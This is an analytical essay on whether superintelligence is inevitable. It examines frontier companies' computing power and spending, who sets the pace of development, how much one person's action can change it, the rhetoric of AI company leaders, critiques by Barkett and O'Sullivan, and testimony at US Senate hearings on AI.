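# Superintelligence and the claim that it is inevitable: whether people can slow its development

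## What it means to call superintelligence inevitable, and who sets its pace

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet. A few companies are trying to, and their leaders have often made inevitability claims, meaning statements that it will come whatever anyone chooses to do. If such a claim is true, people who vote, protest or change jobs to slow superintelligence are wasting their time. But people who believe the claim when it is false give up influence that they have.

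### The terms

Definitions of superintelligence differ slightly, mostly in wording. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a nearer milestone, as a system that combines autonomy, breadth and competence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. Aguirre uses "superintelligence" for the highly superhuman version, which could replace whole companies or nations, whereas AGI would replace individual workers.

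Frontier companies train the most capable AI models. They are usually listed as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. All of them now use AI to write code and run research. When AI systems help build more capable successors in this way, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it may speed up progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) says it is the main reason AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he sees the process from inside but is also an interested party.

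People who want to slow AI development propose different measures. Pacing means deliberately slowing improvement in AI capabilities without stopping it. A pause is a temporary halt to training or using more capable models. A ban is a legal prohibition on building superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions hold.

*How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, illustrates the difference between pacing and a pause. It suggests that a government could make each frontier company use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, so progress would continue slowly. If the customers' share rose to 100%, there would be a pause because no computing power would remain for training.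 A ban instead forbids building a specified kind of system and leaves existing models alone. The *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

All of these need a way for outsiders to verify that a company or country is keeping to a limit it promised. Amodei proposes putting independent evaluators inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee, which bank supervisors sometimes have.

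The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the idea of superintelligence is itself confused. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species. In a passage that the technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call "intelligence" and "superintelligence" slippery concepts and split intelligence into capability and power. In their view, a system can be extremely capable while people and organisations keep control of it. They don't mean that AI is unimportant, and in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title.

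If they are right, a claim that superintelligence is inevitable is mistaken whatever date it gives, because it treats many future decisions about how to use and control machines as a single event. Narayanan also doubts that recursive self-improvement has got very far. In a more recent note, he argues that handing tasks to AI is not the same as automating a research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. But although he is sceptical of the concept of superintelligence, he considers a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successor with no people involved, a real danger and a better target for regulation.

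### Four claims in one word

"Inevitable" can carry at least four claims.

1. Superintelligence is possible, and somebody will build it some day.
2. Somebody will build it soon.
3. It will come at the present speed and in the present form, from the same few companies, with ever more chips and ever more of the research done by AI.
4. Nothing an ordinary person does can matter.

A good argument that superintelligence is possible does not show that people are helpless, though an audience may hear it that way. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. Williams points out that the views common among people who work on AI safety (self-improvement, superintelligence and a transformed world, all imminent) each combine a direction with a speed and a scale. One can accept the direction and doubt the rest. Aguirre's *Keep the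 Future Human* accepts more than most do, reporting a strong scientific consensus that AGI is possible and describing superintelligence as rapidly approaching on the current path, but it still calls superintelligence "far from inevitable".

Even if somebody will build superintelligence some day, it could happen in 2028 or in 2090, and the builder could be a company that answers to nobody or an international project that has spent decades on safety. People mostly argue about when it will be built, by whom and how carefully, and the claim that it will happen eventually doesn't settle any of those questions.

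If superintelligence instead comes soon, slow methods such as electing a different legislature lose much of their value. It would still be undecided who builds it, what outsiders may inspect, and whether a developer must hold back a model that behaves badly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, who fully intends to keep building, argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and societies do, and rejects the comparison to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster.

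The claim that development will inevitably continue at its present speed and in its present form comes closest to implying that people are helpless, because it leaves the fewest possibilities open. It can be read in two ways. As a forecast, it means that development will in fact continue as it is now. Such a forecast can come true precisely because few people tried to change anything, so its accuracy wouldn't show that they couldn't have. As a claim about what would happen whatever people did, it does imply helplessness, but only by assuming it. It then needs separate evidence about what happens when people try to change the course of development, which a chart of rising computing power doesn't provide.

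The claim that superintelligence is inevitable is also shaky as a forecast. Luke Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The leading developers' capacity has grown faster still, partly because they have taken a larger share of the total, but that share can't keep rising for long. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, illustrates this with two companies that together start with 20% of the world's supply and grow a third faster than the whole. They would hold about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. For them to keep quadrupling their computing power every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI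 thinks this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. Progress would continue because chips and methods would keep improving, but growth in computing power, one of its main drivers, would slow without anyone having decided to slow it.

Companies also set the pace. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to the announcement that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The delay is short, but it shows that the company chooses its schedule.

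None of this refutes the claim that people are helpless, which could be true even if superintelligence never arrived. A shortage of chips might delay it for decades while voters and employees had no say. To establish that people are helpless, one would have to identify who sets the pace and show either that ordinary people cannot influence them or that their decisions change nothing.

### Who sets the pace now

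Few organisations are involved. Training and running advanced AI takes enormous computing power, or "compute", and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much of it the five largest frontier developers had at the end of 2025. The estimates are given in equivalents of the H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval |
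|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as advertising and recommendation systems, biology and robotics. Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI could track at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware from cloud companies.

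Amazon expects to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the total at $720–740 billion, including over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but the increase shows up in national accounts. Matthew Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, puts US business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings at 2.5% of GDP, compared with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. Between July and September 2026, computing power and the infrastructure for it cost Anthropic almost $10 billion. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

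Spending on this scale gives investors a say in the pace of development. In October 2026 shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell almost 13% in a day and lost $500 billion in value, as Morgan Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Investors had more than one complaint, including slow growth in search, so the fall didn't reflect only their views on AI. But the four big spenders had 70% less free cash flow over the past twelve months than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. With less cash left over, they depend more on shareholders and lenders to stay patient.

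Senior researchers have a say in the pace of development because they are scarce. When Meta was trying to catch up in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered top researchers very large pay packages and personally delivered soup to some of them.

Chip makers hold a chokepoint, a scarce input to AI development that few actors control. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre equipment in one quarter of 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion went to the largest cloud companies, according to the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026), in *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. Smaller cloud companies and frontier developers bought the other $47.5 billion, and they rely on Nvidia's financing to do so. When Nvidia tightened its financing terms, their share of sales fell slightly, from 45.3% to 44.1%. Tunguz doesn't show that the terms caused all of the drop, but a chip maker's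 credit policy helps determine who can train what.

Electricity suppliers affect the pace of development because someone has to generate the power that data centres use and connect it. OpenAI's data centres drew on about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Delays anywhere in the supply chain slow development. For example, Microsoft cut its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because outside firms were late in delivering capacity.

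Governments can overrule most of the others. Cathy Bogaart and colleagues (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US government therefore has more compute to regulate than any other. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little preparation. Aguirre argues that governments could check and enforce limits through the supply chain, because only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips. Amodei warns that some kinds of agreement among rival companies to slow down are legally difficult without government support.

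Very few people can make decisions in any of these groups. Everyone else has to influence those who can, either from outside or from lower positions within the groups. Voters help choose the people who write the rules. Employees can refuse work, organise colleagues, or leave. Residents can object when a company needs local permission for a data centre, and litigants can ask a court to stop or penalise what a company does. Campaigners try to change what other people want and what politicians believe they want. Customers can choose one company's product over another's, and investors can vote their shares or withhold money. Many people hold several of these roles at once without having thought about it.

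Even a weak role can have more influence than it seems to. Amodei describes asking new recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they had turned down. After a few had done this, he says, those companies almost always took much more interest in the practice. This is an employer's flattering account of its own influence, and it includes no specific cases. The mechanism is still believable, because companies that compete for scarce people notice why they lose them.

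### What one person's action is worth

A simple formula makes the question of influence more precise:

expected effect = chance that the action tips a decision × change that the decision makes

"Expected" here means the average result if the situation could be repeated many times. The change is the difference from what would have happened otherwise, so an engineer who resigns changes very little if an equally able replacement starts soon after.

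The numbers in this example are all invented. A bill to slow the development of superintelligence can become law only if a legislative committee approves it. A constituent spends ten hours trying to persuade one undecided member of the committee. There is a 1 in 500 chance that this changes the member's vote, and a 1 in 20 chance that the committee is so evenly split that this vote decides the outcome, so the constituent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing the committee's decision. If the committee approves the bill, it has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming law, and the law would delay superintelligence by a year, so approval adds 36.5 days of delay on average. A 1 in 10,000 chance of adding 36.5 days means that the constituent's ten hours of work delay superintelligence by an average of about five minutes.

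The expected five-minute delay from ten hours' work applies to everybody, so across eight billion people it comes to about 80,000 person-years. Whether that is a lot depends on what people do with the time, and the estimate changes greatly with its inputs. If the law only drives training abroad and delays superintelligence by one month, the expected delay shrinks to 26 seconds. If the person doing the persuading is an old friend of the legislator and has a 1 in 5 chance of success, it grows to almost nine hours. Most disagreement about individual influence is about such inputs, which nobody knows well.

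Thresholds make it hard to estimate one person's chance of tipping a decision. Suppose a company will change a policy only if at least 500 employees sign a letter (again an invented figure). A signature changes the outcome only if exactly 499 others sign, and nobody who signs knows whether that will happen. If any number of others from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 1,000, which is not negligible. If everyone is sure that only 50 colleagues will sign, the chance is practically zero, so nobody bothers and the letter fails as expected. People's belief that they are powerless can therefore make them powerless. Assigning credit is also difficult, because if exactly 500 people sign, each can truthfully say that the letter would have failed without them, and adding up their individual effects would count the same policy change 500 times.

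Companies face a similar collective-action problem among themselves, in which all would gain from restraint but each has reason not to go first. Persuading one company to slow down may therefore achieve little, but the same effort could achieve far more if it helped create a rule that binds every company at once.

Efforts to slow AI or make it safer can also backfire. Amodei admits that there is a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading company has more power to pull others towards careful practices but also accelerates the field by being ahead. An engineer who joins the most careful company to make AI safer may therefore bring superintelligence closer. A campaign that succeeds in holding back a cautious developer but leaves a reckless one alone could also do harm. Days of delay are a crude measure because their value also depends on when they come. The AI Futures Project calculates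 that most of the extra time from a fixed cap on research computing would come while AI is still relatively weak, when the group thinks that time is least useful.

People also disagree about whether delay is good. Amodei favours pacing but considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Lifland would presumably count the constituent's five minutes as a gain, though somebody who expects AI to cure a parent's disease next year would count them as a loss.

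## How company leaders describe superintelligence as bound to come

Leaders of frontier AI companies seldom say outright that superintelligence will come whatever anyone does. More often they say that stopping it would be very hard or that it has started to arrive, or they take its arrival for granted and discuss how people will use it. Listeners may take all of these to mean that superintelligence is inevitable. But a leader can think that somebody will build it some day without thinking that it will come soon or on the present course, or that the public has no say. The leaders' texts differ a good deal on these points.

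### What they have written

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by its chief executive Sam Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, makes the most compact case that superintelligence is bound to come. They called it "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. They thought it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" to stop superintelligence because the benefits are tremendous, the cost of building it falls every year, more and more groups are trying, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Stopping it, they wrote, would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

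The argument from falling costs is partly right. If a given level of ability takes less computing power each year, inspectors who could watch a few dozen huge data centres now would later have to watch thousands of smaller ones. But falling costs mostly help those who follow. Being first has become far more expensive since 2023, as Anthropic's computing bills show, and only a few companies can afford it. The remark about the technological path assumes its own conclusion, because it gives no reason why people can't leave the path.

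In the same post the founders proposed an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, that could inspect and audit any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. They also suggested pacing, in which developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. An agency that could enforce a low limit could presumably enforce a limit of zero, at least while training still needs enormous sites. The founders therefore weren't claiming that nobody can change the present course. They didn't use the word "inevitable", but The Decoder reported them as saying that the emergence of a super-AI "is inevitable".

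Some investors object to any restriction in principle. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm has invested billions of dollars in AI companies, is a prominent supporter of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants people to develop AI as fast as possible. In March 2024 he tweeted that "restricting AI means restricting math, software, and chips", according to Fortune (2024). His objection is that limits would interfere with things everybody uses, which is a separate matter from whether superintelligence will come. Amodei replied on stage that one can call anything math, including a brain. Chips are also a poor example, since they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers and the US government already restricts their export.

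In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Altman writes as if the matter were closed: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, and nothing that crosses it can come back. His reasons are mostly about speed. He says that the hardest scientific insights are behind us and that several processes now feed themselves. Researchers use AI to improve AI, which he calls "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", revenue from AI pays for more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots. These reasons amount to a claim that superintelligence will come soon and on the present course. The feedback is real, but people have to keep it going by deciding each year to spend the revenue on data centres and by granting the building permits.

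Altman's forecast that 2026 would bring systems that can "figure out novel insights" has held up well. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof, made with the company's Claude model, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Already in June 2025, when social media users were arguing over the event-horizon claim, Fortune (2025) wrote that new research suggested Altman might be right.

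In Altman's account, society adapts to superintelligence, because people are "capable of adapting to almost anything", and decides on "broad bounds" within which users are free. This is close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society can only adapt. Altman does let society set bounds as well as adapt, but those bounds apply to what people do with superintelligence, and OpenAI would build it whatever bounds society chose.

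Amodei is harder to classify because he hedges more. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay, is mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and democracy. In it he defines "powerful AI" as, roughly, a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work alone for weeks. He thought it might be one or two years away but might take considerably longer. In a passage about politics, which Emilio Barkett (2026) quotes in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Amodei says that humanity was already heading for democracy and the rule of law, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could speed this up. This is a hopeful claim about human values and doesn't imply that anybody must build AI.

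Amodei was much blunter in January 2026, when he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, "Stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable." He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that its creation "was probably inevitable the instant humanity invented the transistor", or perhaps when people first controlled fire. If one company holds back, he says, others will get there nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies holds back, authoritarian states will carry on, since nobody could make them stop. He adds that there is so much money in AI, trillions of dollars a year, that even mild rules struggle to pass.

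Amodei claims that somebody will build powerful AI, that this will very probably happen within a few years, and that nobody can change its course by much. But the remark about the transistor gives little support to the second and third claims. Transistors date from 1947, and a prediction that has gone unfulfilled for nearly eighty years could go unfulfilled for a few more decades without being wrong. Amodei also doesn't think people are helpless. He writes that humanity's survival depends on its character and determination.

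Amodei even describes a way to slow down a little. Democracies could deny authoritarian states chips and chip-making equipment for a few years, then use that lead to build more carefully, under laws that bind all their own companies. He doesn't think the lead could last longer, because China would learn to make the chips itself. This proposal conflicts with his claim that substantial slowing is "fundamentally untenable". If export controls can hold China back for years, substantial slowing is possible, at least when one side imposes it on another. Amodei denies that both sides could agree to it. Later in 2026, he called for American companies to pace their work.

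In the same essay, Amodei warns against believing that doom is inevitable, which he calls "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also be self-fulfilling.

Two leaders at Meta have taken nearly opposite positions. Zuckerberg set out a plan to give everyone superintelligence, which Mion (2026) covered in August in *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. Zuckerberg's *The Future is for Everyone* opens by predicting that people will be using superintelligence "in the next few years". He assumes this with almost no argument. He then says that the "defining questions of our age" concern who gets to use superintelligence and for what purposes, and doesn't include the question of whether to build it.

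Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, reacted to the Riemann proof in November 2026 by posting that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He reasoned that the models would clearly be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research, and that the remaining obstacles were "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". Wang also criticized the industry view that superintelligence is inevitable and safety the only problem left, calling it "lazy thinking", although his own phrase sounds like a claim of inevitability when read alone. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, adds that Wang urged the industry to leave its "default path". After a backlash he wrote: "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable."

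Wang thus claims that superintelligence will come soon, but denies that it must come on the present course or that people are helpless. These views are consistent, because people may be able to slow something that is otherwise coming soon. He cited Meta's months-long delay of its Muse model as evidence that leaders have a choice. But Meta was speeding up in other ways, and over the same year it raised the lower end of its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $115 billion to $135 billion.

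### Sentences in which nobody decides

*The Compulsory Imaginary*, a February 2026 paper by Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, examines how such writing makes a company's plans look like the natural course of history. It compares two essays from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, of about a thousand words, and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, of about ten thousand. Barkett takes the term "imaginary" from sociology, where it means a shared picture of a desirable future that powerful institutions promote until people no longer notice its assumptions. Barkett reads each essay closely for what it includes, omits and takes for granted, then looks for what the two have in common despite their different styles. Because competitors have an incentive to sound different from each other, Barkett reasons that any rhetorical moves they share must be partly due to something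 about their position.

The most important device here is what Barkett calls teleological naturalisation, which means telling the story of a technology as though it had always been heading for its present goal. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to "the path to the Intelligence Age", and the word "path" implies a route that existed before anyone took it. He writes that after thousands of years "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into thinking machines. The "we" is everybody who ever lived, so no company or investor appears. He calls this perhaps the most consequential *fact* in history, where he could have written "decision". He sums up decades of rival research programmes and enormous investment as "deep learning worked".

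Barkett calls that last phrase passive. It is grammatically active, but its subject is a technique and it mentions no people. Later texts by company leaders contain many similar sentences, such as statements that the takeoff has started or that superintelligence is arriving. "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power," Amodei writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*, without mentioning that his own company, Anthropic, is among those handing it over. He also describes powerful AI as something that seems almost to "emerge spontaneously" from the right mix of data and computation, although someone at Anthropic has to approve that computation.

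It would be unfair to conclude much from grammar alone. People say that the railway came to their town without meaning that no one laid the track. A better test is to name the people responsible and see whether the sentence is still persuasive. "Superintelligence is arriving" becomes something like "Meta, OpenAI, Google and a few others are trying to build superintelligence and expect to succeed". The forecast is the same, but a reader of the second version is more likely to ask whether they should build it.

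Barkett finds three other devices in both essays. First, each writer rejects the role of prophet but still prophesies. Amodei says he has avoided the subject of AI's benefits partly because he dislikes AI leaders who talk like "a prophet leading their people to salvation", but he goes on to forecast the end of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan. Second, each admits to risks without changing his conclusions. Altman grants that the story won't be "entirely positive" and in the same sentence calls the upside tremendous. Third, each makes his company seem indispensable without discussing it as a business. Neither mentions competitors, revenue or obligations to investors, and both use "we" sometimes for the company and sometimes for the human race.

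Much of this is convincing as a description of how the essays persuade, but it is weaker as an explanation of why they are similar. Barkett grants that the two men may have imitated each other, or may both have wanted to reassure investors and regulators, but thinks the essays are too alike for that to be the full explanation. The evidence is two essays in the same genre from the same few weeks. The writers are also less independent than the argument requires, since Amodei was a vice-president at OpenAI until he left to start Anthropic in 2021. The theory may also be impossible to disprove, because it treats a writer who ignores the risks as foreclosing debate and one who mentions them as absorbing criticism. Barkett sees this problem and proposes checking whether an admission narrows the claims that follow it. But Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including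 the speed of the physical world and the need for data, and Barkett concedes that this is a real analytical effort before treating it as decoration.

Barkett also says that both essays present advanced AI as historically inevitable. That fits *The Intelligence Age* reasonably well, though Altman lists "human will" among the things that pave his path. It fits *Machines of Loving Grace* less well than *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei applies the word "inevitable" to powerful AI. Wang is also a difficulty if running a frontier laboratory pushes people towards inevitability claims, because he heads Meta's laboratory and avoided such claims for at least one weekend. Barkett, however, limits the theory to companies in the position of OpenAI and Anthropic and leaves Meta for others to study.

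As Barkett says, none of this shows that readers of the essays came to believe that superintelligence was inevitable. Other methods are needed to find out whether they did.

### What the claim leaves out

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is more interested in who benefits than in style. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, he argues that companies manufacture inevitability through choices about money, attention and legitimacy. He writes that technology leaders mean "you can't stop us" when they say that nobody can stop progress.

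He first objects that the claim conceals decisions. Microsoft chose to invest $13 billion in OpenAI. In November 2023 OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Altman over doubts about his candour, many employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan uses this story to show that capital wins. It did on that occasion, but the outcome also depended heavily on a few identifiable people. If the employees had backed the board, someone else would probably have been running the company that year.

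O'Sullivan then argues that a company that says it is building humanity's last invention can ask investors to overlook its lack of steady profits. By some estimates, OpenAI was worth $500 billion when he wrote. He thinks the public carries the risk, because private investors keep the profits if the breakthroughs come, while everyone else is left with power-hungry data centres and a distorted industrial policy if they don't. He is only partly right, since shareholders also lose money when confidence drops, as Alphabet's did in October 2026. But shareholders chose to take that risk, unlike most people who live near a data centre.

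He also argues that predicting superintelligence helps bring it about. Investors put money in because superintelligence seems near, researchers choose work that looks like the future, and governments hold off regulating to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other approaches to AI are then left short of money and researchers. This is the most useful part of his argument, because it explains how a claim of inevitability could become more accurate as more people accept it. But it undercuts his suggestion that superintelligence is mere speculation, since money can only speed up something that engineers are able to build.

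His point that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the twentieth century is also weaker. That record was a fair reason for doubt for a long time. But less than a year after his article appeared, Alpöge announced the Riemann proof made with Claude, and those premature forecasts are now weak evidence about how near superintelligence is.

As alternatives, O'Sullivan describes Indigenous organisations, such as the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, that treat data as a shared resource and require collective consent for its use. Trade unions have negotiated limits on software that manages workers, and some technologists design small models that communities can run on little power. These projects show that people can build AI without aiming at superintelligence, but not how to get a frontier company to stop aiming at it, because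 a community model in Canada takes nothing away from Google. To do that, he proposes other measures, including requiring companies to prove a system is safe before they release it and setting international limits on the most dangerous research.

His point about consent is harder to answer. He argues that citizens don't need to understand how neural networks learn to decide whether the police should use them to predict crime, and that the same goes for whether to pursue superintelligence. OpenAI's founders partly agreed in 2023, when they said that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds of AI systems but admitted that they didn't know how to arrange it. Two years later, in the essay that announced the takeoff, Altman was still urging the world to start that conversation. On that timetable, the public would discuss how to live with superintelligence after the companies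 had already decided that it will be built.

O'Sullivan also believes that talk of superintelligence distracts governments from present harms, such as software that sets the pace for warehouse workers and fires the slow ones. OpenAI's 2023 post gives this some support, since it called for strict oversight of future systems but said that models below a high threshold should be exempt from licences and audits. O'Sullivan also says that the leaders' self-appointed role as guardians calls for minimal regulation, but not all of them take that position. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei asks for mandatory outside testing and for a government power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models, including his own company's.

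### Whether the leaders believe it

Many people suspect that the leaders have commercial motives for what they say. Quartz described Amodei's January essay as a warning delivered from "a podium built out of venture capital". In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), a report on his June proposals, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Fortune (2026) reported that many readers wondered how far to trust OpenAI's motives when it published ideas for an economy with superintelligence in April 2026. The same day, The New Yorker published an 18-month investigation that raised questions about Altman's trustworthiness on subjects including safety.

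The leaders' defenders can reply that the worry came before the profits. Amodei says that he read the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies when it came out, about 25 years ago, and that it had a profound impact on him. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. O'Sullivan himself traces the idea of machines that improve themselves to the mathematicians John von Neumann in the 1950s and Irving John Good in the 1960s, who had no AI company to promote. This history makes it unlikely that anyone invented the danger to raise money.

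The belief in inevitability may not be as old as the fear, or as free of self-interest. Joy was worried and thought people should give up whole fields of technology. Amodei was worried too, but he rejected that solution. A person can sincerely fear a technology for decades and still find the arguments for building it more convincing after founding a company that builds it.

Another reply is that frightening people can't be such good business, since most technology chiefs play the risks down. Andreessen fights restrictions, and Zuckerberg says he is surprised that so many AI developers talk of doom. Amodei says people in the industry often blame public hostility on poor marketing, but he thinks people are worried because the risks are real. His warnings have brought him trouble as well as attention. In 2025 he defended his motives in a dispute with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, and pointed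 out that Anthropic openly shares its safety research (Fortune, 2025). The charge that he wants rules to shut out competitors is also hard to reconcile with the laws he has backed in California and New York, which exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

These are decent reasons to believe that Amodei means what he says about danger. But Zuckerberg, who plays down the danger, takes the arrival of superintelligence just as much for granted, so the claim that it is coming suits companies whether or not they stress the danger.

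In any case, a prediction can serve the person who makes it and still be true. Suppose that a reader thinks it equally likely that people can and can't slow superintelligence. (All the numbers here are invented.) If they can't, 90% of company leaders would say so. If they can, 60% would say that they can't, because it suits them. When a leader says that nobody can slow it, the reader should move from 50% to

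0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 60%.

If leaders would make the claim equally often whether or not it was true, a reader who started at 50% should stay there. A leader's self-interest makes the statement weak evidence, but it doesn't push the estimate below where it started in either case. The reader has to judge the claim by the reasons given for it.

Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight. Amodei made one when he asked for a government power to block his own models, and so did Wang when he said the path is not inevitable, because that takes away an excuse his own laboratory could use. A company that calls slowing down untenable gives up nothing and avoids having to explain why it doesn't slow down.

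Company leaders see unreleased models and can judge what the next one will do, so their forecasts about capability deserve attention. They have no such advantage in forecasting what voters and governments will accept. In January 2026 Amodei cited the failure of even common-sense proposals in Washington as a sign of how hard it is to restrain AI at all. By June he wrote that a "remarkable public backlash" and clearer evidence of the risks had made policymakers "unusually open" to action.

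## Whether calling a technology inevitable makes people accept it

Companies have also put their case to lawmakers. A US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024, and Altman and Amodei were among the 21 witnesses. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the 15 hours of testimony to see how the technology industry influenced what senators thought they could do about AI.

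### What senators heard

Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then grouped similar statements from their testimony into themes. Three recurring ideas were that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies that build it are serving American values. This method, thematic analysis, is good for finding which ideas people relied on, but it can't show how far a witness changed a senator's mind. Leach also gives typical examples of each theme without counting how often it occurred.

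The bluntest example came from William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, who told the third hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He argued that the algorithms are public and that anyone can send AI software anywhere in the world. This is a good argument against trying to recall software that people already have, but a much weaker one against limiting the next, larger model, which somebody has to train on scarce chips like those Nvidia sells.

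At the first hearing, Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people and institutions have time to adjust, with building something very powerful in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". He didn't call AI inevitable, but Leach calls this contrast a false dichotomy because it assumes the technology will be built and leaves people to decide only when and how to release it.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, went further at the second hearing, saying of a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Earlier in 2023, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two of the hearing's witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed it. Blumenthal compared AI to the gold rush in the Wild West, with everybody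 trying to get to the gold, no rules and hardly any enforcement. He also thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away.

Leach takes this as an example of how belief in inevitability determines what a legislator will consider. But half of Blumenthal's reason for his forecast was the lack of rules, which a senator is better placed than most people to change. He may only have meant that companies wouldn't pause voluntarily, in which case he could still think a law could make them.

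Leach quotes Senator Cory Booker saying that nobody can put the genie back, but it is unclear that Booker got the idea from the industry. He said it at the first hearing, and Dally didn't testify until the third. Senators' statements about AI's benefits are better evidence of industry influence. Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems couldn't do so yet. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

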